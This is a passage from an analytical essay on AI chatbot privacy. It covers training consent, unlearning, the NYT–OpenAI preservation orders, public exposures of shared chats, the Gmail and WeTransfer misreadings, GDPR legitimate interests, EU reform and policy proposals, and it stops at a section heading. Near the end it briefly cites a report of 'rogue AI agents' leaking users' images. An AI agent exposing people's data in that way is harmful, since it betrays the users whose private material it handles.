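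Xu and colleagues distinguish unlearning from two easier steps. A company can delete the stored record, which leaves the model unchanged, or block an answer, which leaves the information inside the model. OpenAI has a filter that blocks protected books and news articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Such a filter can protect people as long as it works, but the company should not describe it as removal.

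Deleting a chat may make unlearning harder. Most of these methods need the unwanted text because they measure how well the model predicts it. If the man deletes his chat in October and the provider erases every copy, the provider no longer has the text it would need to remove the chat's influence from the September model.

### People who never agreed

The man's chat is mostly about his sister, who has not seen the notice, may not have an account, and has no setting to change. If the provider treats his click as consent, it can cover at most the use of information about him. However well he understands the terms, she has not agreed to the use of information about her.

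Telling a chatbot about someone else is ordinary. In a June 2025 court filing, OpenAI (2025) mentioned "learning about a loved one's illness" and wedding vows as examples of what people use ChatGPT for. People can expose others on social networks too, but the Coffee Shop's registration form asked for information that would normally be about the new member. Someone asking a chatbot for advice about a relative, an employee or a former partner can hardly avoid describing that person.

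Even specialists can overlook people mentioned in someone else's chat. When Mireshghallah and Li list who is harmed when a chat leaks, they name the user. They include bystanders mainly where the information was already public or where someone uses a model to guess things about them. The sister's case fits neither category, because her drinking was not public and her brother typed it into the chat himself. Only he and the provider know that he did.

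Removing her name helps only partly, because details such as her lost teaching job may still identify her. The man could leave those out too, and the masking prompts described earlier might remind him to. That would protect her better than any consent he could give, but it depends on him making the effort for her.

### Uses that nobody can list in advance

A company that trains a model often cannot say what people will do with it, whereas a company that sells a profile can at least name the buyer and the purpose at the time of the sale. Malki and colleagues list this uncertainty and users' limited understanding of memorisation among the reasons why users struggle to consent meaningfully to training.

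In the same court filing, OpenAI told the judge that other businesses build its models into services for healthcare, finance, translation and legal research. A person who chats about a recipe and leaves training on may slightly improve a tool that a law firm uses three years later. Nobody could have put that use in the notice, and a list of every conceivable use would be too long to read and still incomplete.

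People can agree to open-ended uses if they know that is what they are doing. Someone who gives clothes to a charity shop doesn't need to know who will wear them. The man might feel the same about his chats, and in the American study of ChatGPT users described earlier, the purpose made no detectable difference to how acceptable people found it to share their conversations. But a donor knows that the clothes are gone for good. Users who expect an opt-out to reverse past training think they can wait to see how the company uses the model and withdraw if they dislike it. That would be a sensible way to deal with uncertain future uses, but opting out does not reverse past training.

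### How a court overrode deletion

Deleting a chat normally removes the stored copy. OpenAI promises to remove deleted ChatGPT chats within 30 days, but a court prevented it from doing so for several months in 2025.

The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 for training on its articles without permission, and other news organisations later joined. The plaintiffs wanted to search ChatGPT conversations for copies of their articles, and complained that OpenAI was deleting some of the evidence. On 13 May 2025, the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to keep all output data it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*).

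Three days later, in a second order, Wang (2025) refused to reconsider. She was concerned that some users might have found a way to read *Times* articles through ChatGPT, heard about the lawsuit and then deleted their chats. If so, the remaining chats would understate the copying.

OpenAI objected that the news organisations had no evidence of this and could already sample the tens of billions of conversations it kept. It also argued, correctly, that the order overrode the privacy choices of hundreds of millions of people, though OpenAI had its own interest in limiting the evidence. The district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he called it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were infringing copyright.

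OpenAI told users in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) that the order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, but not Enterprise or Edu. The company stored the chats separately, limited access to a small legal and security team, and could use them only to meet its legal obligations. The order therefore extended retention without allowing any new training.

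OpenAI's deletion policy made an exception for chats that it had to keep for legal or security reasons, so the company had not exactly broken its word. But someone who read that exception would probably have imagined an investigation into a particular account, and would have had little reason to expect that a newspaper's copyright claim could suspend deletion for nearly everyone with a personal account.

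The two sides later agreed to end the arrangement, and the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025), dated 9 October, ended the general duty to keep newly deleted chats as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already set aside, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving data from accounts linked to a list of websites, wherever the account users were.

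OpenAI could therefore still have a chat a year after an American user deleted it in June 2025, but not a chat that a user in France deleted on the same day, unless the French account was linked to one of those websites. Neither user could have learned this from the terms they accepted.

The news organisations also won access to chats through a separate demand, which required OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) describes these as a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024. Stein upheld this demand too, in January 2026. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the safeguards that Wang had considered sufficient: the sample was a small part of the total, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order limited what the other side could do with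 the chats. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs.

Similar orders may follow elsewhere. In *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*, Maatman, Donoho and Ryan of the law firm Duane Morris tell AI companies to expect them and to build systems that can pause deletion by user, region or product.

In July 2026, the news organisations accused OpenAI of hiding and destroying evidence and asked the court to punish it (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). That accusation gives the company a strong reason to keep everything it set aside. In November, the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on the main claims (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). The October 2025 order sets no date for erasing the chats that users had deleted.

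## Public misreadings of AI data terms: shared chats, Gmail and WeTransfer

In the British survey, people who were wrong about opting out of training mostly thought it protected them more than it did. In the mistakes that made the news in 2025, some people overestimated their privacy and others underestimated it. Some ChatGPT and Meta AI users published conversations that they apparently meant to keep private or share only with a friend. Gmail and WeTransfer users protested against AI training that both companies said was not happening.

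### ChatGPT conversations in Google's results

In mid-2025, when a ChatGPT user shared a conversation, a box titled "Public link created" showed a web address where other people could read it. The box had a "Copy link" button and an empty checkbox labelled "Make this chat discoverable", with the line "Allows it to be shown in web searches" below. Willison (2025) reproduces the screen in *The ChatGPT sharing dialog demonstrates how difficult it is to design privacy*. A user could copy the link and send it to a friend without ticking the checkbox.

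Fast Company's *Google could be reading your ChatGPT conversations* describes nearly 4,500 shared chats that reporters found by searching Google for part of the web address the chats had in common. People had written about addiction, physical abuse and their sex lives. ChatGPT did not show their names, but some gave enough detail to identify themselves. 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google* describes a much larger collection that a researcher had downloaded. It included discussions of confidential contracts and many requests for LinkedIn posts.

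OpenAI first defended the labelling as "sufficiently clear" (Morris, 2025, *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google*). It then removed the checkbox and began having the pages removed from search engines. Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, wrote that the feature gave people "too many opportunities" to share things by accident.

Nobody knows how many of the 100,000 conversations were made searchable by accident. Some people may have been willing to let strangers read their LinkedIn drafts. Calculating an error rate would also require the number of people who saw the checkbox, which OpenAI has not published. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users at the time, or roughly 7,000 for every searchable conversation, but most of them had probably never opened the sharing screen. Stuckey's statement is still fairly good evidence that accidents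 were common enough to matter, because OpenAI had an interest in saying the opposite.

Willison thinks the confusion over the checkbox was reasonable, though some commentators were baffled that anyone could misread such a plain option. To understand it, a user had to know that a page can be open to anyone with its address and still be missing from Google, and that ChatGPT could control whether Google listed it. Willison adds that hardly anyone would want a private chat in Google, so a user might well have concluded that the option couldn't mean that. "Discoverable" could also have sounded like something the person receiving the link needed in order to open it. In either case, the user would have read the option but guessed its meaning from what seemed sensible.

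### Meta AI's public feed

Meta launched a separate app for its chatbot in April 2025. It included a Discover feed, where people could see other users' conversations and images. Chats were private by default, and Meta promised in its announcement that "nothing is shared to your feed unless you choose to post it". To publish a chat, a user had to press "Share" and then "Post".

Business Insider's *Mark Zuckerberg has created the saddest place on the internet* (2025) describes posts there. One person had asked for help with a letter to a judge in a child custody case and included a phone number and email address. Another was talking to his wife, who had died of cancer. Posts showed people's real Instagram or Facebook names. Some included voice recordings, at least two of which seemed to come from people who didn't know the app was listening.

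The reporter contacted more than 20 people whose posts had appeared in the feed. Only one replied, a man who had asked about car repairs and had not meant to publish the chat. One reply is too few to estimate how common the mistake was, and Meta gave no figures. But there are other signs that people published chats by mistake. Strangers warned some users that their posts were public, and Engadget's *Meta warns users to 'avoid sharing personal or sensitive information'* mentions a man who added "keep this private" to posts that everyone could already see.

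It is unclear how much warning these people had. Graphic Online's *Meta AI searches made public*, based on BBC reporting, quotes a message shown before a post went out, "Prompts you post are public and visible to everyone". Engadget describes this message as new in mid-June and found that it seemed to appear only the first time someone shared. The Mozilla Foundation's petition *Meta* (2025) says Meta "briefly" introduced a mandatory warning screen. People who posted in April and May may therefore have seen no warning this explicit.

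By August, the button was labelled "Post to feed", and text explained that the feed was public and "anyone can see it". A separate option next to it let users share a link with specific people. Willison calls this wording excellent, but notes that Meta may have only just introduced it. Engadget had also noticed fewer text conversations in the feed by then, though it couldn't say whether Meta had made a permanent change.

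Rachel Tobac, a security specialist quoted by several of these outlets, argued that people have a settled idea of what a chatbot is and don't expect it to include a social media feed. Her explanation is plausible, but the feed was on the app's opening screen, so many of these users must have seen other people's chats before posting their own. They may have thought Meta had chosen those chats as examples, or never connected them with the "Share" button.

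### Links that spread further than people expected

Similar exposures followed at other companies. Mireshghallah and Li report that public links exposed more than 370,000 Grok conversations. In July 2026, Reddit users found a Google search phrase that returned a long list of shared Claude chats. Some reportedly contained names, addresses and keys to cryptocurrency wallets. Nolan (2026), in *A trove of users' seemingly private conversations with Anthropic's Claude AI chatbot*, reports that the search soon stopped working, but many of the pages still opened for anyone who had the URL.

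Claude's users had less to misread than ChatGPT's. According to TechSpot, Anthropic told them that "anyone with the link" could view a shared chat but did not clearly warn them about search engines. Axios' *Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search* (2026) reports Anthropic's position that a shared chat can turn up in search results only after somebody posts the link where search engines can reach it, such as on a forum. So a user who sends a link to one friend could fully understand Anthropic's sentence and still not foresee that the chat could appear on Google if the friend posted the link.

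### Gmail and the "smart features"

On 19 November 2025, Dave Jones (@eevblog) told Gmail users on X that they had been "automatically OPTED IN" to letting Gmail read their messages and attachments "to train AI models". He wrote that they had to turn off "smart features" in two places to stop it. The post had nearly 150,000 likes when PC Gamer published *'These reports are misleading'*.

The setting's text stated that Gmail, Chat and Meet use people's content and activity "to provide smart features and personalize your experience", and did not mention training. The smart features include suggested replies, spelling correction and adding flights from an email to the user's calendar.

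Google replied on 21 November that it had not changed anyone's settings, that smart features had existed for years, and that it did not use Gmail content to train its Gemini model. The security company Malwarebytes had published an article repeating the claim and corrected it the next day. In the corrected version, *Gmail can read your emails and attachments to power "smart features"* (2025), Malwarebytes admits that it contributed to "a perfect storm of misunderstanding". It blames vague wording, the association of "smart" with AI, and the timing, since Google was adding Gemini to its other products and a new lawsuit accused Google of giving Gemini access to Gmail without consent. The correction was incomplete, because the article still tells readers to turn off both settings "or AI training may continue".

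Google's reply answers Jones's claim about training much better than the claim that the settings were on by default. The evidence on the second claim is mixed. BGR's *Google Does Not Read Your Gmail To Train Gemini AI Models* (2025) cites a ZDNet test in which the settings were on in three accounts, two of them newly created. BGR's own writer found them partly on in one account and still off in another where he had disabled them long before. BGR concludes that Google does not seem to enable smart features without consent, but this is hard to reconcile with ZDNet's results for the new accounts.

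Even Google's denial about training was narrower than the accusation, because Jones wrote "AI models" and Google answered about Gemini. In April 2026, Google's *Here's how we built Gmail to keep your data secure and private* (2026) widened the promise to all its "foundational AI models", the large general ones. Google didn't say in either statement whether it trains smaller models on email, such as spam filters. Outsiders can't check what Google trains on, but there is no evidence that it trained Gemini on people's inboxes, and a user who believed that it did was making a privacy-safe error. Users who turned the settings off because of that belief also turned off the calendar entries and suggested replies.

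According to Inside Class Actions, two plaintiffs sued Google, alleging that it had switched Gemini on by default in Gmail, Chat and Meet, where it used to ask people to opt in. A federal judge dismissed the case in July 2026 because the plaintiffs had described what Gemini could do with their data without showing that it had done so. She let them file an amended complaint, according to MLex's *Claims against Google over Gemini AI privacy dismissed by US judge* (2026). She did not decide whether Google had valid consent.

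### WeTransfer's licence

WeTransfer is a service for sending large files, popular with photographers and designers. According to PPC Land, it announced new terms on 1 July 2025 that were to take effect on 8 August. Clause 6.3 gave it a perpetual licence, which it could pass on to others, to use people's files for "operating, developing, commercializing, and improving the Service or new technologies or services". These uses included improving "machine learning models that enhance our content moderation process", meaning software for detecting prohibited files.

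PetaPixel's *WeTransfer Changes Policy After Concern It Could Train AI on User's Photos* (2025) reports that some photographers took this as permission for WeTransfer to use their files for AI or sell them to AI companies. The company told the BBC that it did not process customers' files with any form of AI or sell them to anyone. It had considered using AI for moderation, but The Next Web (2025) quotes it as saying that the feature "hasn't been built or deployed in practice". By 16 July, it had replaced the clause with a shorter one that did not mention machine learning.

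People who thought WeTransfer was already training AI on their files were wrong, if the company's account is true, but those who thought the terms would allow it were right. Malwarebytes (2025), four months before its mistake about Gmail, read the clause as letting WeTransfer train AI on any document a customer uploaded, which is close to the clause's wording. The clause introduced moderation with the word "including", as one example of a much wider permission, and "new technologies or services" could easily cover an image generator, although a careful lawyer might argue that the machine-learning part covered only moderation. The WeTransfer case is therefore a privacy-safe error about what the company was doing, and at most a small error about its terms.

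The replacement terms let WeTransfer use files for "operating, developing, and improving the service". They are narrower because they drop new technologies and commercial uses. However, chatbot companies use phrases like "improving the service" to cover training, so a customer who relied on the new text alone could not rule out that WeTransfer would use their files to train a machine-learning model for moderation. WeTransfer reassured people mostly through its public statement and by removing the words that had alarmed them.

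### Why the mistakes may have gone in different directions

The two groups came across the terms differently. ChatGPT and Meta AI users saw them in the middle of doing something else, with nobody there to explain what a button did. Most people who worried about Gmail or WeTransfer probably heard about the wording from someone already alarmed by it. Alarmed people are also more likely to post about the terms than someone who opens Gmail's settings and decides that they are about spelling correction, so the most worrying interpretation reaches the most people, many of whom never see the text.

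If this is right, the same clause could produce privacy-unsafe errors in people who click past it and privacy-safe errors in people who learn about it from a viral post. But this hypothesis is based on only four incidents. Both quiet choices were about visibility and both public outcries were about AI training, so the subject might explain the difference instead. The Coffee Shop experiment is slight evidence against that explanation, because its participants' mistakes about visibility were of both kinds, while their mistakes about selling were mostly privacy-unsafe.

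News coverage is also a poor guide to which mistakes people make, since some kinds leave nothing for a reporter to find.

| Subject | User thinks she is better protected than she is | User thinks she is less protected than she is |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Her chat turns up in Google or on a public feed | She never shares the chat, and nobody hears about it |
| Training | The company trains on her chat out of sight | She protests, and the post spreads |

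The 2025 incidents fall into the two cells that outsiders can see. The surveys found many people in the bottom-left cell. Likes don't measure how many people belong in the bottom-right cell. PC Gamer writes that hundreds of thousands of people believed the claim about Gmail, but people can like a post as a precaution, or because they are annoyed with Google, without being sure that it is true.

An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would show people a clause about training and a clause about visibility, either during sign-up or in an alarmed post, and test whether they overestimate or underestimate what each clause allows. The direction of the mistakes should differ between sign-up and the post for both clauses if the way people hear about terms matters, and between the clauses if the subject matters more.

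### The 2026 leak of ChatGPT images

Some exposures result from security failures, not from misreading the terms. Barrett (2026), in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images*, paired news of such a leak in September 2026 with advice on opting out of training. The leak would have exposed even users who fully understood OpenAI's terms, so it is not evidence that anyone had misunderstood them. Mireshghallah and Li likewise list "uninformed consent" and a "compromised provider" as separate causes in their classification of leaked chats.

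The advice may be worth following for other reasons, but chats stay stored after a user opts out, so a later leak could still expose them. A reader who turned off training because of this news and then felt safe from leaks would be making a privacy-unsafe error.

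## Rules that do not depend on users understanding a notice

In June 2024, Meta emailed its European users about a change to its privacy policy. The email was cryptic, but people who followed its links could work out that Meta planned to train AI on their Facebook and Instagram posts without asking for their consent. Pesch (2025), in *AI hot mess*, describes this episode and the court cases that followed.

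Meta was relying on legitimate interests, a legal ground that doesn't require anyone to have read or understood anything before training starts. It depends instead on whether the company can justify the training and whether people who object can stay out of it.

On 6 June, noyb, a campaign group founded by the privacy activist Max Schrems, announced complaints in 11 EU countries. The Irish data protection authority, Meta's lead regulator in the EU, then asked the company to wait. Meta returned to the plan in April 2025, announcing that it would train on adults' public posts and comments and on people's interactions with its chatbot, Meta AI. Training began on 27 May.

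### The legitimate-interests test

Under Opinion 28/2024 (EDPB, 2024), a company must meet three conditions to rely on this ground for training a model.

The company must first have a legitimate interest, which is usually an easy requirement to meet. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), Meta's was its economic interest in developing and marketing a new AI product.

The training must also be necessary for that interest. Another firm, Slaughter and May, says this means there should be no less intrusive way of achieving the same purpose. A chatbot company would have to explain why it needs ordinary users' conversations when it could use artificial ones or chats from volunteers.

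Finally, people's interests and rights must not override the company's interests. Whether they do depends on how the training could affect people, what people could reasonably expect, and what the company does to reduce the harm, such as replacing names with codes. A company could pass the first two steps and fail this one because its chats contain many medical details.

The law firm Baker Botts says people's reasonable expectations depend on factors including the information they received, the setting in which the company collected the data, and its relationship with them. This is slightly circular, because a company can make a use of data more "expected" by announcing it in a document that hardly anyone reads. But the information is only one factor, so a line in a privacy policy shouldn't by itself determine what people reasonably expect.

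When a company relies on legitimate interests, people can also object under Article 21 of the GDPR for reasons connected with their own situation. The company must then stop processing their data unless it can show compelling grounds to continue. The EDPB adds that companies should explain how they use personal data in AI models in an accessible and understandable way.

### The Cologne ruling

On 12 May 2025, the consumer organisation of the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop Meta's AI training before it began. According to heise online's *Urgent decision*, the organisation acted quickly because data is hard to get back once it has gone into an AI model. The court refused the request on 23 May.

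The judges accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest and found no equally effective, less intrusive way to train its systems, according to Digital Watch's *German court allows Meta to use Facebook and Instagram data*. In weighing the two sides, they noted that Meta had announced its plans in 2024, had told users about their right to object, and would not start until late May. They ruled for Meta even though the posts might include sensitive data and data about minors, according to an account on the legal news site Mondaq.

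The ruling is weakest on sensitive data. The GDPR has stricter rules for data about matters such as health, religion and political opinions, and legitimate interests is not among the exceptions that permit its use. The court reasoned that the purpose of those rules did not require applying them here. Pesch finds this the most irritating part of the judgment, and Germany's federal data protection commissioner called the decision "unbelievable", according to heise online's *Cologne ruling*.

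The law firm Freshfields (2025) finds the ruling convincing and points out that it agrees with the Irish regulator and the EDPB's opinion. But Pesch reports that the regulator's view was a one-page statement, issued the night before the hearing, that cited no provision of the GDPR. The EDPB's opinion sets out a test and does not approve Meta's training.

Pesch also reports that the judges changed their position overnight. This account comes from two people who attended the hearing, one of them on the consumer organisation's side, and the official minutes don't record what the judges said. In any case, the court had 11 days to decide a hard question in urgent proceedings, and its ruling does not bind other courts. A second attempt to stop the training failed in August, when a court in Schleswig-Holstein ruled that the applicant had waited too long for the case to count as urgent.

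The ruling is a weak precedent for chatbots. It concerned posts that anyone could already read, and Pesch says the court assumed that the AI interactions were public too. Someone who describes a rash to a chatbot has a much stronger claim that she didn't expect anyone else to use what she wrote. A chatbot company could answer that, unlike a company that scrapes the web, it collects data from its own users and can inform them directly.

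### Objecting still takes a notice that works

European Facebook users who wanted to object had to know that Meta planned to train AI on their posts, know that they could refuse, and find the form. Pesch writes that Meta hid the option so well in its apps that content creators and news outlets published step-by-step guides. Users later received in-app notifications or emails about the training, according to a second account on Mondaq.

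The right to object doesn't help someone who, like many Coffee Shop participants, misunderstands the notice. If she thinks the company won't use her data, she has no reason to look for a form. Timing also matters, because an objection to Meta covers only future use. In the British survey of chatbot users, 29% knew that they could opt out of training and 7% had done so. Relying on legitimate interests would not raise those percentages, and would only mean that the company no longer has to describe the other 93% as having agreed.

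Relying on legitimate interests is more honest than claiming consent, but it shifts the risk of a misunderstanding from the company to the user. When a company needs consent, a user's confusion can make that consent invalid. Under legitimate interests, training goes ahead unless she objects, and if she misunderstands the notice, she may not know to object.

Even a user who fully understands a privacy notice can protect only part of her data. Meta states, in information Pesch quoted in September 2025, that it may still train on data about people who have objected if that data appears in someone else's public post. Meta doesn't train on private messages between friends unless someone in the conversation shares them with its AI, so one friend can decide for the other. People without an account have no way to object to what others post about them.

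The balancing test protects these people more than the right to object does, because a regulator can require a company to filter out identifying details even if they have never heard of the training. Pesch is highly critical of Meta but gives it some credit for announcing the training and offering a way to object, which gave users more say than its rivals had. Many X users learned from a viral post that X was training its chatbot, Grok, on their tweets by default.

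### The EU plan to write AI training into law

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed adding Article 88c to the GDPR, which would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interests as a legal ground for developing and running AI systems. The EU's data protection authorities replied in February 2026 that the article was unnecessary because companies can already use that ground in some cases (summarised in the EDPB's *Digital Omnibus*).

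In April, the member states' draft rejected the article, and Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported the rejection as final. By 21 May the idea was back, Tar and Newman (2026) reported in *AI systems may rely on ‘legitimate interest,’ EU simplification package draft says*. On 21 October, the Council, which represents the member states, adopted a negotiating position that includes the article as Article 88bis.

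Readers disagree about what that text would do. *AI* (noyb, 2026) argues that companies would automatically have an overriding interest whenever they use data in the context of AI, which Schrems calls "digital expropriation". *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) interprets the text as keeping the balancing test, because the new article refers to the existing legal ground, which includes that test.

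Cornelißen's reading seems more natural, but noyb's worry is reasonable. According to PPC Land, the data protection authorities had recommended that any such article explicitly mention the three-step test. If the final law leaves it out, companies will find it easier to argue that lawmakers have already done the weighing. Supporters see that certainty as the article's purpose. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), published on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market, recommended adopting the Commission's article.

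The right to object may also end up weaker than the Commission intended. The Commission's proposal mentioned an unconditional right, while the Council refers to Article 21, which noyb describes as an opt-out in specific cases. Both the Commission and the Council would allow sensitive data in AI training only if it ends up there incidentally. Under the Council's text, companies could not deliberately collect such data for training and would have to delete any they found. If deletion was technically impossible, they would have to keep the data out of the model's answers and away from third parties.

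Germany supported the position, according to noyb, but Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. Both could be partly right, since the objections that Rudl attributes to Germany concern cookies and the lack of an impact assessment, not AI training.

None of this is law yet. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and that in early October its camps still disagreed widely. The EU institutions will then negotiate with each other, and until they finish, a chatbot company in Europe has to pass the existing test.

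### Italy's case against OpenAI

Whether companies have to pass it depends on enforcement, and the record so far is poor. Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in late 2024 after finding that the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data "without having an adequate legal basis" and failed in its duty to inform people, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. The authority also ordered a six-month information campaign on radio and television, in newspapers and online.

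The Court of Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), written the next day, says the annulment overturned the substance of the decision. The law firm ADVANT Nctm's more detailed *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) says the court did not rule on the substance.

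The court held that Italy lacked jurisdiction and should have passed the case to Ireland. When a company has its main EU establishment in one country, that country's regulator leads on cross-border cases. Ireland's regulator had recognised OpenAI's Irish company as the group's main EU establishment in February 2024, nine months before the Italian decision. Italy argued that it could still rule on the older violations, but the court disagreed.

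ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish regulator to take up the open questions, including whether OpenAI had a legal basis for training. More than three years after the events that prompted the case, Italian users have not received answers to these questions or the information campaign.

### The United States

American law has no general equivalent of the balancing test. In *Safeguarding Data Privacy and Well-Being for AI Chatbot Users*, King (2025) told a U.S. House committee that chatbot developers face little or no oversight in how they handle what users tell them. Twenty states, including California, had passed consumer privacy laws by then. The federal health privacy law covers doctors' records but not what a patient types into a general-purpose chatbot.

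Two California rules require companies to publish figures that outsiders can check. Under the state's consumer privacy act, companies must report each year how many requests about personal data they received and fulfilled. A 2025 law, SB 243, requires operators of companion chatbots to report how often they refer users to crisis services. Neither reporting requirement stops a company from training on chats.

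In July 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a federal bill that would go much further. It would let people sue companies that train AI on their personal data without their express prior consent. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current term ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

The Federal Trade Commission is using its existing powers. In October 2026, it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on privacy policies, safety incidents and safeguards. An inquiry into unfair or deceptive practices can lead to orders against a company, but it does not create a general rule about training.

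### Six proposals, by what they ask of the user

| Proposal | What the user has to do | What happens if she does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Training off by default | Switch it on if she wants to contribute | No training |
| Consent that expires | Answer again at intervals | Training on new chats stops |
| History separate from training | Find the training switch | The default applies |
| Sealed Mode | Choose it for a sensitive topic | Ordinary terms apply |
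| Fixed limits on use | Nothing | The limits apply |
| Software that acts for her | Set her preferences once | The software's default applies |

King recommends that Congress adopt the first of these. The case for it is strongest for people who don't know they have a choice, who made up 71% of the British sample. Turning training off by default would keep all of their chats out of training. It would also protect people who never had a choice, such as a woman whose brother tells a chatbot about her drinking problem.

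The main objection is that companies would lose useful data. Few people change a default, and those who volunteered might not resemble everyone else. Meta defended its European training by arguing that its AI should learn from people's "cultures, languages and history", which a small group of volunteers might not represent. It is unclear how much the loss would matter. Pesch doubts that even Meta knows whether training on social media posts will improve its models much. Anthropic managed with training off by default until September 2025, although its decision to change suggests it expected the chats to be valuable.

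King also proposes that developers remove personal information from the chats they train on, and leave out whole conversations on sensitive subjects such as health. This would help a user who switches training on and has forgotten about it by the time she falls ill and asks the chatbot about her illness. But models might then get worse at answering health questions, which many people ask. King concedes that removing personal data from huge training sets may be difficult and expensive.

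### Consent that expires

A company could let consent expire after, say, a year and then ask again. This would address both users who have forgotten that they agreed and those whose circumstances have changed since. Answering one question a year would be little burden for someone who uses a single chatbot.

But people may click through the renewal too. In the KidsZone experiment, about 97% of parents consented whether or not they had passed the quiz. A yearly prompt from every service would also repeat the problem of cookie banners, which have taught people to dismiss such questions as fast as possible. Including a comprehension quiz each time would add to the burden.

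The Council's plans for cookies would help by letting users refuse with one click and by barring websites from asking again for the same purpose for at least four months after a refusal. Applied to chatbots, this suggests that consent should expire automatically but a refusal should last until the user changes it, so that companies can't keep asking until users give in. The switch would also have to be off by default for turning it on to count as consent under the *Planet49* ruling.

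### Separating history from training

Christakis recommends that companies let people keep their full chat history with training off, and store chats for the same length of time whether or not users allow training. Clicking the thumbs-up button would no longer override an opt-out. These changes would give a user's choice the effect it appears to have. ChatGPT already lets users keep their history without training, so the first change is feasible.

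Equal retention is harder because a company that trains on a chat needs to keep a copy for some time. If it had to keep everyone's chats for the same length of time, it might keep them all longer instead of deleting the training data sooner, so a regulator would also have to set a maximum. The proposal doesn't help people who never open the settings, so it works best with a protective default.

### Sealed Mode

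Christakis's main proposal is a separate, clearly labelled space for sensitive conversations, starting with health and wellbeing. Christakis, in *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, lists six protections that would apply there by default:

- no training on the conversations, apart from narrow safety exceptions that the company defines in advance
- personalisation that stays inside the sealed space, where the user can view and delete it
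- no advertisements, and no use of the conversations to choose advertisements elsewhere
- short retention and quick deletion
- human access only in exceptional cases, under set criteria that an auditor can check
- strict access controls, permanent logs and regular independent review

Temporary chats already stay out of the user's history and training data, but staff may still be able to read them, and the chatbot can't draw on them afterwards. In Sealed Mode, someone managing diabetes could return to the same conversation for months without exposing it to routine review.

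The case for singling out health information is that people both share it and want it protected. Christakis cites a 2024 Consumer Reports survey of more than 2,000 American adults, in which 45% thought chatbot companies should never store health information. In a Deloitte survey, 62% of people who used generative AI were willing to discuss medical topics with a chatbot. Users would have to understand only that the sealed space is for such topics.

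But she would have to remember to use it. Someone who asks for help with a work email may mention her depression in the third message, and if she stays in the ordinary chat, she gets none of the protection. The provider could offer to move her when its software detects a health topic, though the software will miss some. The label might also make people less careful than they should be, since the safety exceptions would still leave some chats unprotected.

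Christakis argues that the technology exists and points to Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests on servers designed so that Apple can neither see nor keep the data. This example supports the proposal's limits on access, but it is weaker evidence for the whole proposal because Apple's system deletes everything after answering, whereas Sealed Mode would have to remember a user's medical history. Building that would cost more than adding a switch. Somebody independent would also have to check it, but Christakis leaves open whether the checker should be a regulator, a certification body or, as the weakest option, the company itself.

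### Limits that apply to everyone

Lawmakers can also forbid some uses outright. King offers health care as a model, since tools built for it cannot pass on patients' data for unrelated purposes. A similar rule for chatbots might ban companies from using conversations about illness to choose advertisements. It would protect people who have never read a notice, and companies could not get around it by placing a consent button where users are likely to click it.

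The usual objection to a ban, which Solove shares, is that it is paternalistic because it also binds people who would gladly share their data. This objection is much stronger against a ban on all training than against a ban on something hardly anyone wants. In the Consumer Reports survey, only 5% of respondents accepted companies selling or sharing health information for purposes such as targeted advertising.

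Fixed limits also need interpretation, as the Cologne case shows. The EU's Digital Markets Act bars the largest platforms from combining personal data from different services unless users consent. Meta wanted to put Facebook and Instagram posts into one training set. According to Pesch's two sources, the judges said at the hearing that this would clearly break the rule. But they ruled in their judgment that the rule covers only the deliberate combination of data about the same person, and that Meta was not building profiles. Lawmakers who want a limit to cover AI training should state that explicitly in the law.

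### Letting software choose

Users could also have a program communicate their privacy choices to websites. The Commission proposed that people set their tracking preferences once, for instance in their browser, and that websites follow them automatically. The largest browser makers would have had four years to add this feature. The EU's data protection authorities strongly supported the aim of reducing consent fatigue. Germany and France warned of harm to European business, and the Council dropped the idea.

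The proposal concerned cookies, but a browser could send "do not train on my chats" in the same way, so one decision would replace hundreds. The signal would work only if the law made companies obey it, and much would depend on the browser's default setting. A browser maker that also runs a chatbot would have an obvious interest in that default.

Software that reads and explains privacy terms is more flexible, and chatbots can already do this. But it can work only from what the company has written. If a policy says that the company "may" use chats for "improvement", the software can't determine whether the company will. Its summary can also be wrong, and the user would have no easy way to notice. The software is probably most useful for finding exceptions, such as the rule about feedback, that a person would not think to look for.

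### Notices as a public record

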